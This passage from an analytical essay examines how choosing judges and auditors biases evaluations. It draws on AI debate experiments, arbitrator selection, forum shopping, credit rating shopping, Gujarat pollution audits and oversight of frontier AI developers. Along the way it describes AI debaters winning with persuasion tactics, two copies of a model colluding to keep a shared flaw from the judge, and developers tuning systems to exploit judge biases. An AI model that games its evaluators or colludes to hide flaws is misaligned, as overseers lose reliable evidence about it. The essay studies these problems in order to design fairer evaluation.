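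The tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but no single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges and backfired with none of the others, so an untested tactic would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater who can try out arguments on the judge beforehand could select them in the same way.

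The two experiments gave conflicting results on speaking order. Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the second speaker, while people seemed to favor the first, since they were right 63% of the time when the true side opened and 41% when it didn't. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the true side opened may just have been easier. Until someone resolves this, having both debaters write simultaneously avoids giving either the last word.

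### How much the judge's starting view matters

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Before and after taking part in a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, these judges said whether a claim about the disease was true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the latter could be chance.

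The published figures also make it possible to calculate how often an advocate of the wrong answer won.

| | Judge agreed with the wrong answer at first | Judge disagreed with it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 81% | 51% |
| Debate | 55% | 15% |

Having an opponent made it much harder to win with a wrong answer, but a judge who already agreed still gave a debater an advantage of about 40 points, compared with 30 for a consultant. Some of this advantage may come from the claims rather than the judges, because people are more likely to start out wrong on a claim that is hard to assess.

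An AI judge's starting view can matter even more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged with a true general belief about the topic written into its prompt, it gave the right answer 91% of the time before the debate and 93% after. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. An advocate of the wrong answer therefore won 7% of debates when the judge was given the true belief and 92% when it was given the false one.

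The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so its resistance to the arguments may partly reflect that instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its mind more often and went from 4% to 20% with a false belief. Whatever the cause of the resistance, whoever writes the judge's prompt could largely decide such a debate.

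Among people, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no significant effect (51.3% to 48.8%). The people who saw a debate started below 50%, so some of their improvement might have happened anyway. They still ended about 9 points above the consultancy group, close to the 10 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

The two studies got different results with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of particular people, and these judges were more accurate than the people themselves, at 78.5%. In the 2026 study, the larger models with assigned beliefs ended at 51% to 61% accuracy, close to the human result. Carro and colleagues suggest their instructions may have suppressed more of what the models already knew.

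Without assigned beliefs, debate significantly changed the accuracy of only two of the eight models tested. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. In line with this, they report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

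Liu and colleagues didn't test consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side, so their results don't rule out that debate is better than consultancy, even if debate also rewards manipulation.

### Letting the opponent object

In a debate, one side loses whatever the other gains from the judge's bias, so the losing side has a reason to object. A consultant who picks a sympathetic judge has no opponent to object, and neither does a developer who reports a benchmark score alone.

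The choice of judge can decide a single debate even if it has little effect on rankings over many debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury judged 60 debates and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) found that replacing GPT-4 with Llama-3-70b as the judge did not significantly change how the debaters ranked.

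Suppose an organizer has five judges, whose leanings toward debater A over debater B are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. When the debaters' arguments are equally good, A wins 50% of the time with the neutral judge, and each point of leaning adds 10 percentage points, so A wins 70% of the time with the judge at 2. Both debaters know the leanings and care only about winning.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the organizer replaces the judge at −2 with one at 3.

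| Procedure | How it works | Judge chosen from −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Judge chosen from −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral choice | A names the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Mutual consent | Both must accept the judge, or the organizer draws one by lot | 0 | 1 |
| Alternating strikes | The debaters take turns removing a judge until one is left | 0 | 1 |
| Ranked lists | Each debater secretly vetoes two judges and ranks the other three; the judge with the best combined rank among those nobody vetoed is chosen | 0 | 1 |
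| Shortlisting | One debater names three judges and the other picks one of them | 0 | 1 |

Suppose debaters A and B take turns striking judges from a pool of five, whose biases run from −2 (favors B) to 2 (favors A). A strikes −2, B strikes 2, A strikes −1 and B strikes 1, which leaves the neutral judge. When the debaters' interests are opposed and the number of judges is odd, alternating strikes always leave the median judge. Making a judge more extreme doesn't change the result, since B would strike a judge at 20 just as it strikes one at 2. If the number of judges is even, whoever strikes first gets an extra strike.

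When both debaters must agree on the judge, each will refuse any judge worse for it than the fallback, so the need for consent protects a debater only as well as the fallback does. A random draw from the balanced pool has an average leaning of 0, so with that fallback A refuses any judge below 0 and B refuses any judge above 0. If the fallback were instead a default judge with a leaning of 1, which favors A, then A could refuse every less favorable judge and get the default.

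None of these procedures corrects a lopsided pool. With the second set of judges, A wins 60% of the time even if B strikes perfectly. The pool includes a neutral judge, at 0, but A strikes that judge and the one at −1. Debaters therefore need a say in which judges enter the pool, or an organizer who fills it without knowing who will debate.

### Unequal knowledge and shared interests

Strikes also work badly for a debater who doesn't know the judges. Suppose A strikes first and always removes the remaining judge least favorable to A, while B strikes at random. From the balanced pool, the last judge left leans toward A by 1.125 on average, and A wins 61% of the time. B would do better if the judge were drawn by lot, which gives each side an even chance.

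The same concern arises when a customer has a dispute with a company that often goes to arbitration. Egan, Matvos and Seru examined whether firms know more than consumers when the two sides select an arbitrator (*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, 2018). Informing both sides should be cheaper with AI judges. Comparing five judges cost Han and Kim very little, so an organizer could test the whole pool and give both sides the results.

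A harder problem is that the debaters may share a goal. Two copies of one model, for example, might each want to hide a flaw they share. Suppose the judge at 1 never notices this flaw, and each debater values keeping it hidden as much as 1.5 points of leaning.

The judge who overlooks the flaw is now worth 2.5 points to A (1 + 1.5) and 0.5 to B (−1 + 1.5), while the neutral judge is worth 0 to both. The strikes begin as before, with A removing the judge at −2, B the judge at 2 and A the judge at −1. But B now removes the neutral judge and keeps the one who overlooks the flaw. Both debaters prefer this result, but it is worse for whoever relies on the verdict.

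An opponent's right to object to a judge protects users only where the opponent's interests match theirs. In case the debaters share an interest that users don't, the organizer can first test whether each judge in the pool notices known flaws, then let the debaters choose only among those that pass.

### Evidence from choosing arbitrators

Unions and employers have helped choose their arbitrators for decades. Bloom and Cavanagh (1986), in *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied 1980 contract disputes involving New Jersey police and firefighters. A state agency sent both sides the same seven names from a list of about 70 arbitrators. Each side vetoed three and ranked the other four. The agency then appointed the arbitrator with the best combined rank among those neither side had vetoed.

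In the 75 cases where both sides followed the instructions exactly, an average of 2.47 names survived the vetoes. Usually only one name would have survived if the sides had wanted opposite things, and about 2.29 would have survived on average if their preferences had been unrelated. Both sides ranked the same person first in 21 of the 75 cases, about twice as many as expected by chance.

Both sides preferred experienced arbitrators, but each also preferred those who had ruled for its side before. Employers liked economists, but unions didn't. Each side was therefore looking partly for quality and partly for favor, and could veto an arbitrator it thought too favorable to the other.

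Bloom and Cavanagh found no sign that the parties misrepresented their preferences. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight dispute this in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014). In later New Jersey records, they found 249 instances in which an employer had ranked the same two arbitrators twice, with neither appointed in between. The employer reversed their order in about a third of these. The reversals could be strategic, but they could also reflect indifference. Bloom and Cavanagh had concluded that the parties had little preference among many of the arbitrators, and a party with no preference would reverse the order half the time.

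De Clippel and colleagues' laboratory experiment is better evidence. They paired 158 students and had each pair choose one of five options, using either ranked lists or shortlisting. Each student received between nothing and $1, depending on the option chosen. One set of payments gave the two students exactly opposite preferences, as in the example with five judges.

In that case, the pairs should have chosen the middle option. They missed it in 27% of matches with ranked lists and 18% with shortlisting. Practice helped, especially with ranked lists. Students who faced these payments at the start of the session missed the middle option 41% of the time, compared with 11% for those who faced them at the end.

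Ranked lists can eliminate the judges that both sides prefer, and practice didn't solve this problem. Suppose both sides favor the same two judges but disagree about which is better. Each can gain by vetoing the other's favorite instead of a judge that neither wants. If both do this, they eliminate both favorites and get a judge they both like less. When the payments gave students preferences like these, ranked lists left both students with a worse outcome than another option would have in 9% of matches, compared with 3% for shortlisting.

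Shortlisting did no better than ranked lists when the students also had a compromise option that both ranked second. The outcome was worse for both students 11% of the time with shortlisting and 12% with ranked lists. Some students who went first left the compromise off the shortlist, so that their own favorite was the only good option on it. Some of their partners then picked an option that was worse for both, apparently to punish them. It isn't clear whether AI debaters would retaliate like this.

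Letting both sides choose the judge can also affect the verdicts. Bloom and Cavanagh note that arbitrators who earn much of their income from arbitration have a reason to split their decisions evenly, so that both sides will accept them again. A company that sells AI judging could have the same reason to make its judge split verdicts evenly, even when one side deserves to win more often.

A search found no experiments in which AI debaters chose, vetoed or struck their judge. Evidence from arbitration suggests that strikes or shortlisting would prevent the most blatant choices, but nobody has measured whether they would make verdicts in AI debates correct more often.

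To find out, researchers could record debates on questions with known answers, then have the debaters strike judges from a pool, and compare the accuracy of the remaining judges with that of judges drawn at random from the same pool. The debaters should see the list of judges only after they finish arguing. Otherwise they could adapt their positions to the judges, as the models did in the 2025 experiment.

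## What happened when courts, rating agencies and auditors could be chosen

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff usually chooses the court alone, and lawyers call it forum shopping when the plaintiff picks the one most likely to rule in their favor. Unions and employers, by contrast, choose their arbitrators together. Courts, rating agencies and auditors have had decades to respond to being chosen, and their record shows how evaluators behave once they learn that leniency brings in work, which experiments with AI judges have not yet tested.

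### Courts that compete for cases

In 2015 plaintiffs filed more than 40% of US patent suits in the Eastern District of Texas, many of them in Marshall, a town of fewer than 25,000 people. Patent law is the same in every federal court, so it shouldn't matter much where a patent holder sues.

In *Forum Selling* (2016), Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly argue that some judges want more cases and, because the plaintiff chooses the court, attract them by pleasing plaintiffs. They point to prestige and the business that lawsuits bring to a town as motives, rather than pay, since federal judges earn the same salary however many cases they hear.

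The Texas judges did this mostly through procedure. They made it hard for defendants to move a case elsewhere, and they discouraged summary judgment, in which a judge ends a weak case before trial. A defendant who expects a long and expensive case will often pay to settle even a weak claim.

A few such judges are enough to affect most cases. Suppose 5 judges in 100 favor plaintiffs, and 60% of plaintiffs choose one of those five while the rest file at random. The five would hear 62% of all cases. A survey of the 100 judges would find almost all of them neutral, even though most defendants would face a judge who favored plaintiffs.

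Fees strengthen the incentive. In an earlier article on the history of the common law, Klerman argued that English judges favored plaintiffs for centuries because they earned fees from the cases they heard and plaintiffs chose among competing courts.

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the US Supreme Court narrowed patent holders' choice of court. It ruled that they can sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated, or in a district where it has allegedly infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. Patent suits in the Eastern District of Texas fell. But many technology companies have offices in Austin, in the Western District, and plaintiffs who filed in that district's Waco division could be sure of getting Alan Albright, its only district judge. Albright, a former patent lawyer who joined the bench in 2018, openly invited patent cases. By 2021 he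 was receiving nearly a quarter of the country's new patent suits.

In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent suits filed in Waco be randomly assigned to one of 12 judges. Filings there fell sharply. Plaintiffs could still use the same courthouse under the same law, so the fall suggests that many had come for the judge. But plaintiffs kept shopping, and the Eastern District soon became the busiest patent court again. Random assignment makes it pointless to shop for a judge within one court, but plaintiffs can still file in another.

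In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, announced a broader rule that suits seeking to block or compel government action should be randomly assigned among all the judges in the district where they are filed. The rule didn't cover patent suits. It was aimed at divisions with one or two judges, where opponents of a national policy could choose who heard their challenge. Republican senators objected, and within days the Conference issued guidance that left the decision to each court, even though the courts that attract shoppers have the least reason to adopt such a rule. The Northern District of Texas, whose Amarillo division was the best-known example, then announced that its judges had agreed to make no change for the time being.

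Pamela Bookman argues in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping* (2016) that forum shopping can give people access to justice they would not get in the obvious court, and can push legal systems to reform. There is also a case for having specialist judges hear technical suits such as patent cases. In 2011 Congress set up a pilot program that let interested judges take patent cases from colleagues who didn't want them. Getting to trial quickly is also a good reason to choose a particular court.

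These are good arguments for having several courts and letting some judges specialize, but weaker ones for letting one side choose the specialist. When two companies agree in a contract on the court that will hear any future dispute, neither knows which of them will be suing, so both want a quick, competent court, and a court competing for that business has no reason to favor plaintiffs.

### Unbiased ratings that end up inflated

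The judges Klerman and Reilly studied changed how they ran cases to attract more of them. Credit ratings show that a result can be inflated even if no examiner changes anything.

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The seller of a bond or similar asset, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model what happens when the issuer can see several ratings before deciding which to publish:

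1. Each agency makes an honest estimate of the asset's quality, which is right on average but contains some error.
2. The issuer sees the estimates and publishes all of them or only the best.
3. Investors take the published ratings at face value and bid for the asset.

Investors dislike uncertainty, so an issuer benefits from publishing a second rating. It does best to show both ratings if they are close and to hide the lower one if they are far apart.

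A simplified version with two agencies shows how much this depends on disagreement. Suppose investors average the ratings they see and add one point for the reassurance of having a second rating. The issuer will then hide the lower rating whenever the two differ by more than two points. The results below assume that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical error of each rating (standard deviation, in points) | How often the issuer hides a rating | Average inflation of the published result (points) |
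|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 72% | 2.12 |

Doubling the error from one point to two quadruples the inflation, because the issuer hides ratings more often and also gains more each time. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expect shopping to be worst for complex assets, on which honest agencies disagree most. Banks were selling increasingly complex assets before the 2008 financial crisis. More competition makes the problem worse in their model, since each additional agency gives the issuer another chance at a high rating. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but they warn that too few investors might be willing to pay for them.

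The result holds only if investors don't correct for selection. If they knew that an issuer had obtained two ratings and published one, they would infer that the hidden rating was lower and bid less. An issuer whose hidden rating was only slightly lower would then publish both, so that investors didn't assume a larger gap. The issuer with the next-smallest gap would have the same reason to publish, and so on, until no issuer gained by hiding a rating.

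That correction works only if investors know how many ratings the issuer saw. Suppose several developers' systems all deserve a score of 70, and the scores different judges give a system have a standard deviation of 4. A developer who tries three judges and reports the best score can expect about 73.4. If readers know only that half of all developers do this, they can only subtract the average inflation, 1.7 points, from every score. That leaves the shoppers with 71.7 and the developers who used one judge with 68.3. Unless developers disclose how many judges they tried, discounting by readers removes the average bias but penalizes developers who didn't shop.

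### Whether agencies were shopped or catered

Skreta and Veldkamp showed that shopping alone could inflate ratings. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang tested whether it did, using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds sold in slices, the safest of which are rated AAA.

Slices that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated AAA defaulted more often than slices with a single AAA rating. If issuers were shopping among honest agencies, the slices with one rating should have defaulted more often, because the issuer may have hidden a lower rating from the other agency. Investors seem to have thought slices with two ratings were safer, since they paid more for them.

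Griffin and colleagues also found that when one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other tended to raise its own rating beyond what its model supported. They concluded that the agencies were catering to issuers. The default rates alone wouldn't establish this, because deals with two ratings may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture, but the upward adjustments are hard to explain as shopping.

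Making issuers publish every rating they receive works against shopping but does little against catering, where all the ratings are already too high.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two other studies with similar findings. Griffin and Tang found that, within one rating agency, the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

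Reformers have mostly left this arrangement in place. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States set up a body to oversee auditors. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of this. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings in advance. When Duflo and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, which is why they had tested one themselves.

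### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

The rules already contained safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time). Proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

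The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories over two years, choosing the factories at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
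- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at factories under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. For fine particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of factories just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Some factories were far cleaner than their audits showed, perhaps because making up an ordinary passing result cost less than measuring.

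| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. They didn't disappear, as the remaining gap in the particle readings shows.

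The most useful evidence comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the change of system, not from finding more honest auditors. Disqualifying bad auditors, which the old rules allowed, would not have fixed the main problem.

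Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for some of the overall difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11.

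Every factory in the new system got all the changes together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether assigning auditors at random works by itself. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor work, even with occasional re-checks. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason to skip it, no matter who assigned them.

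The data offer some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Auditors under it reported higher pollution from the start, a year before accuracy affected their pay. When accuracy pay began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, although nobody randomized the timing and something else may have changed that season. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate if one of their clients had recently been re-checked, which suggests that the prospect of re-checks matters on its own. The data don't isolate the effect of assigning auditors by lot.

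### Who picks the examiner of an AI developer

Developers of the most advanced AI systems are now getting outside examiners too. These examiners have a broader job than an AI judge, because they assess the developer's safety controls as well as its models, but who chooses them matters for the same reasons.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies should establish four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes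 it as formalizing industry self-regulation and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Because the companies set up the layers themselves, they also hire the external auditor by default. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. In American public companies, a committee of independent directors, not management, must appoint the financial auditor and set its fee. An AI developer could help fill the gap by giving its new board committee the same job, although those directors would still owe their loyalty to the company.

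Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Like Gujarat's requirement, this ensures that audits take place. But if the developer picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient so that it is hired again the next year.

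The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI systems, tries to define independence in its standard AEF-1. The standard bars the developer from exercising organizational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The developer can still choose the evaluator, so it can comply by picking a lenient one that it doesn't control.

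In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that even AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are too weak. Its checklist covers only evaluation staff who currently also work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left, recent consultants and anyone with a job offer pending. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer was "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The standard also doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Goodfire became an outside assessor of OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman adds that no such checklist can deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

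None of these examples shows that an evaluation was wrong. In the first, the published assessment disclosed the job talks, so readers could take them into account. The stake in Goodfire would, if anything, tempt an evaluator to be too harsh, while a developer shopping for an evaluator wants a lenient one.

A more practical defense is that few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for a developer. But AEF-1 could close the gap without disqualifying them by adopting the disclosure rule of the journal *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites as a model. *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

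The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, argues that outside assessments can confirm a developer's findings, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves developers room to decide when that is.

Amodei has proposed a closer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of what is needed "extremely naive". He says auditors need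 access to people more than to documents, but worries that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" and expects commercial motives to influence what Anthropic redacts. Gujarat's auditors visited for about a day at a time, so we can't judge from that experiment how serious the risk of cultural capture is.

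A developer can gain as much from choosing an audit's scope as from choosing the auditor. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the real case of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

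Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, much like the central fund in Gujarat, so that an assessor no longer depends on one developer's fee. But the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund. Developers who jointly control the money could still prefer lenient assessors, whereas the polluters in Gujarat had no say over their fund.

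The other proposal is to have the government run the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for regulating frontier AI, notes that with only about five leading developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to do it. It also warns that the framework's mandatory tests by CAISI would do little to constrain developers if CAISI lacked staff, because it could not block a release and developers could go ahead once a deadline passed.

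The price of private audits matters too. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Its author, an auditor, has a commercial interest in saying so, but evidence from Gujarat supports the concern. The average factory there paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost far more to do properly.

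### Which lessons carry over to AI judges

Re-checking is far easier with AI judges. A proper audit in Gujarat cost roughly $900, and the colleges could repeat only a fifth of the measurements, days later, when pollution might have changed. Han and Kim paid less than half a cent per verdict. At that price, an evaluator can have several judges regrade every answer, and the answers don't change in the meantime. But a second AI judge only adds another opinion, while the colleges measured the pollution itself. Human labels are closer to the colleges' measurements, but they are still expensive.

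A developer can also test how lenient a new AI judge is in an afternoon, while plaintiffs had to work out a court's habits from years of cases. Both shopping for a lenient judge and detecting that someone has done so therefore take less time with AI judges.

The finding about complex assets should also apply to AI judges. A developer has most to gain from shopping on open-ended tasks, where honest judges disagree. It can also hide an unfavorable verdict more easily than an issuer could, because a private run involves no equivalent of the rating agency, which would know about the verdict.

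The auditor's dependence on fees carries over least to AI judges, because a judge model doesn't earn anything from a favorable verdict and can't take a bribe. Some parts of the Gujarat package may therefore be unnecessary, and drawing the judge by lot could achieve more on its own than it would have in Gujarat. Waco is the better comparison, because Albright was on a fixed salary and the lottery alone drove plaintiffs away. However, someone still has to run the judge and report the verdict honestly, and that person may well work for the developer.

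The company that provides the judge can also have interests that the model lacks. It may sell one of the systems being compared, and it can change the judge with an update. Evaluators can also cater to the people who choose them without being paid a fee, as the judges in Texas did. People who create a benchmark want developers to use it, and a default judge that gives high scores would make it more attractive. If a benchmark is strict and draws its judge at random, a developer who dislikes it can report results on another benchmark, just as patent holders left Waco for Marshall.

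## Assigning judges at random, in rotation or as a panel

An organizer can keep developers from choosing the judge by using a fixed rule to assign judges once the answers are final. The simplest rule is to pick one judge at random for the whole evaluation. The organizer can also pick a judge at random for each answer, rotate through the judges from one answer to the next, or have every judge in the pool grade every answer.

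### Four designs at the same cost

Zhu and colleagues calculated how far a system's score would typically land from the score the whole pool would give it. The result depends on three variances:

- J: how much the judges differ in the scores they give this system, which combines the judge offset and the judge-system interaction.
- A: how much the system's own answers to the same question differ in quality.
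- N: the remaining noise, such as a judge's varying reactions to individual answers.

Let n be the number of questions, c the number of verdicts the organizer can collect per question, and K the number of judges. The formulas leave out the random variation in which questions the benchmark contains, because it is the same for every design.

| Design | Variance of the score | Typical error for Qwen, 5 verdicts per question | Wrong top system, 5 verdicts per question | Wrong top system, 50 verdicts per question |
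|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | J + (A + N)/(n × c) | 0.98 points | 51% | about 50% |
| New judge for each answer | (J + A + N)/(n × c) | 0.08 points | 33% | 7% |
| Rotation | (A + N)/(n × c) | 0.07 points | 20% | 0.2% |
| Every judge on every answer | (K × A + N)/(n × c) | 0.08 points | 27% | 2.5% |

The errors for Qwen come from putting Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench estimates (J = 0.947, A = 0.266, N = 1.486) into the formulas, with 80 questions and five judges. The last two columns come from their ranking test, which resampled the data 5,000 times for each design. The top system counts as "wrong" if it isn't Gemini, which comes first when all five judges grade everything.

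Collecting more verdicts from a single judge averages out other errors but not the judge's own bias. The five judges disagree about the winner, so one chosen at random is wrong about half the time, however many answers it grades. On MindEval, where the systems were further apart, a single judge picked the wrong winner 20% of the time and the other designs never did.

Most of the benefit comes from using more than one judge, even when each question gets only one verdict. Drawing one judge at random for all 80 questions removes the developer's choice, but Qwen's score still depends on which judge is drawn, with a standard deviation of √0.947, or 0.97 points. (The 1.09 points given earlier treats the five judges as a sample from a larger pool.) Drawing a new judge for each question cuts the standard deviation due to the judges' average differences to √(0.947/80), or 0.11 points. Under rotation,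 each judge grades 16 questions, so those differences cancel exactly.

Other errors remain however the organizer assigns judges. Noise in answers and verdicts contributes 0.15 points of error, and the random choice of questions contributes 0.14. Qwen's total error is therefore 0.99 points with one judge, 0.23 with a judge drawn at random for each question, and 0.20 with rotation.

Having every judge grade every answer does worse than rotation here because it uses all five verdicts on one answer per question, while rotation spreads them over five answers. The two designs perform equally well for Gemini and Claude, whose answers varied very little in quality. The comparison also leaves out the work of producing answers. If each answer takes an AI agent hours, the organizer may have only one per question. Five verdicts on that answer would then cut Qwen's noise from 0.15 points to 0.08. They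 would also give readers a full table of judges and systems for calculating every judge-system interaction.

When the purpose is to compare systems, the organizer should draw one judge for each question and have it grade every system's answer, so that a lenient judge helps all of them equally. Over 80 questions, drawing judges separately for each system's answer adds about 0.10 points of error to the gap between GPT and Gemini, compared with about 0.03 when the systems share a judge on each question. Across the whole pool of judges, the two systems are only 0.03 points apart, so separate draws could easily reverse their order.

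None of these designs corrects a bias that the whole pool shares. Zhu and colleagues measure error from the pool's average, so if all five judges overrate confident answers, rotation will overrate them too, and the measured error will not include that bias.

### When developers adapt to the pool

The formulas also assume that developers do nothing in response. Suppose instead that a developer fits its system to one judge in a pool of K, gaining f points with that judge. If a share t of the gain carries over to the other judges, the expected gain under a random draw or rotation is

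f × (1 + (K − 1) × t) / K

A developer might tune its system to one of five judges and gain a full point with that judge. If the evaluation then picks one of the five at random, and none of the gain carries over to the other four, the developer gains 0.2 points on average. If half the gain carries over, the average is 0.6, and doubling the pool to ten judges lowers it only to 0.55. If all five judges share the bias that the developer is exploiting, the developer keeps the whole point every time, and no method of assigning judges helps.

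Random assignment therefore gives developers a reason to look for biases that judges share. How well a trick transfers to other judges seems to depend on the judge it was learned against. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that tricks learned against some judges partly fooled a judge from another model family, while tricks learned against another judge hardly did. Sometimes every judge in a group has the same bias, as when all five of Yue and Vance's judges shared a doubt about former capitals.

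Drawing one judge for the whole evaluation gives a developer the same average gain from fitting as rotating the judges does. If the gain doesn't carry over to other judges, the single draw gives the developer a one-in-five chance of the full point, while rotation gives a certain 0.2. A developer who needs half a point to pass would prefer the single draw, and one who needs a tenth would prefer rotation.

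Unlike a lottery, rotation in a known order also lets a developer work out which judge will grade each question and write for that judge, with headings and bullet points for one and plain prose for another. The developer then gains f on every question rather than on a fifth of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions first, because if a benchmark repeats five topics in a fixed order and five judges take turns, each judge will grade only one topic. An organizer who expects developers to tailor answers to judges must also keep the shuffled order secret until the answers are final.

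### How much a panel adds

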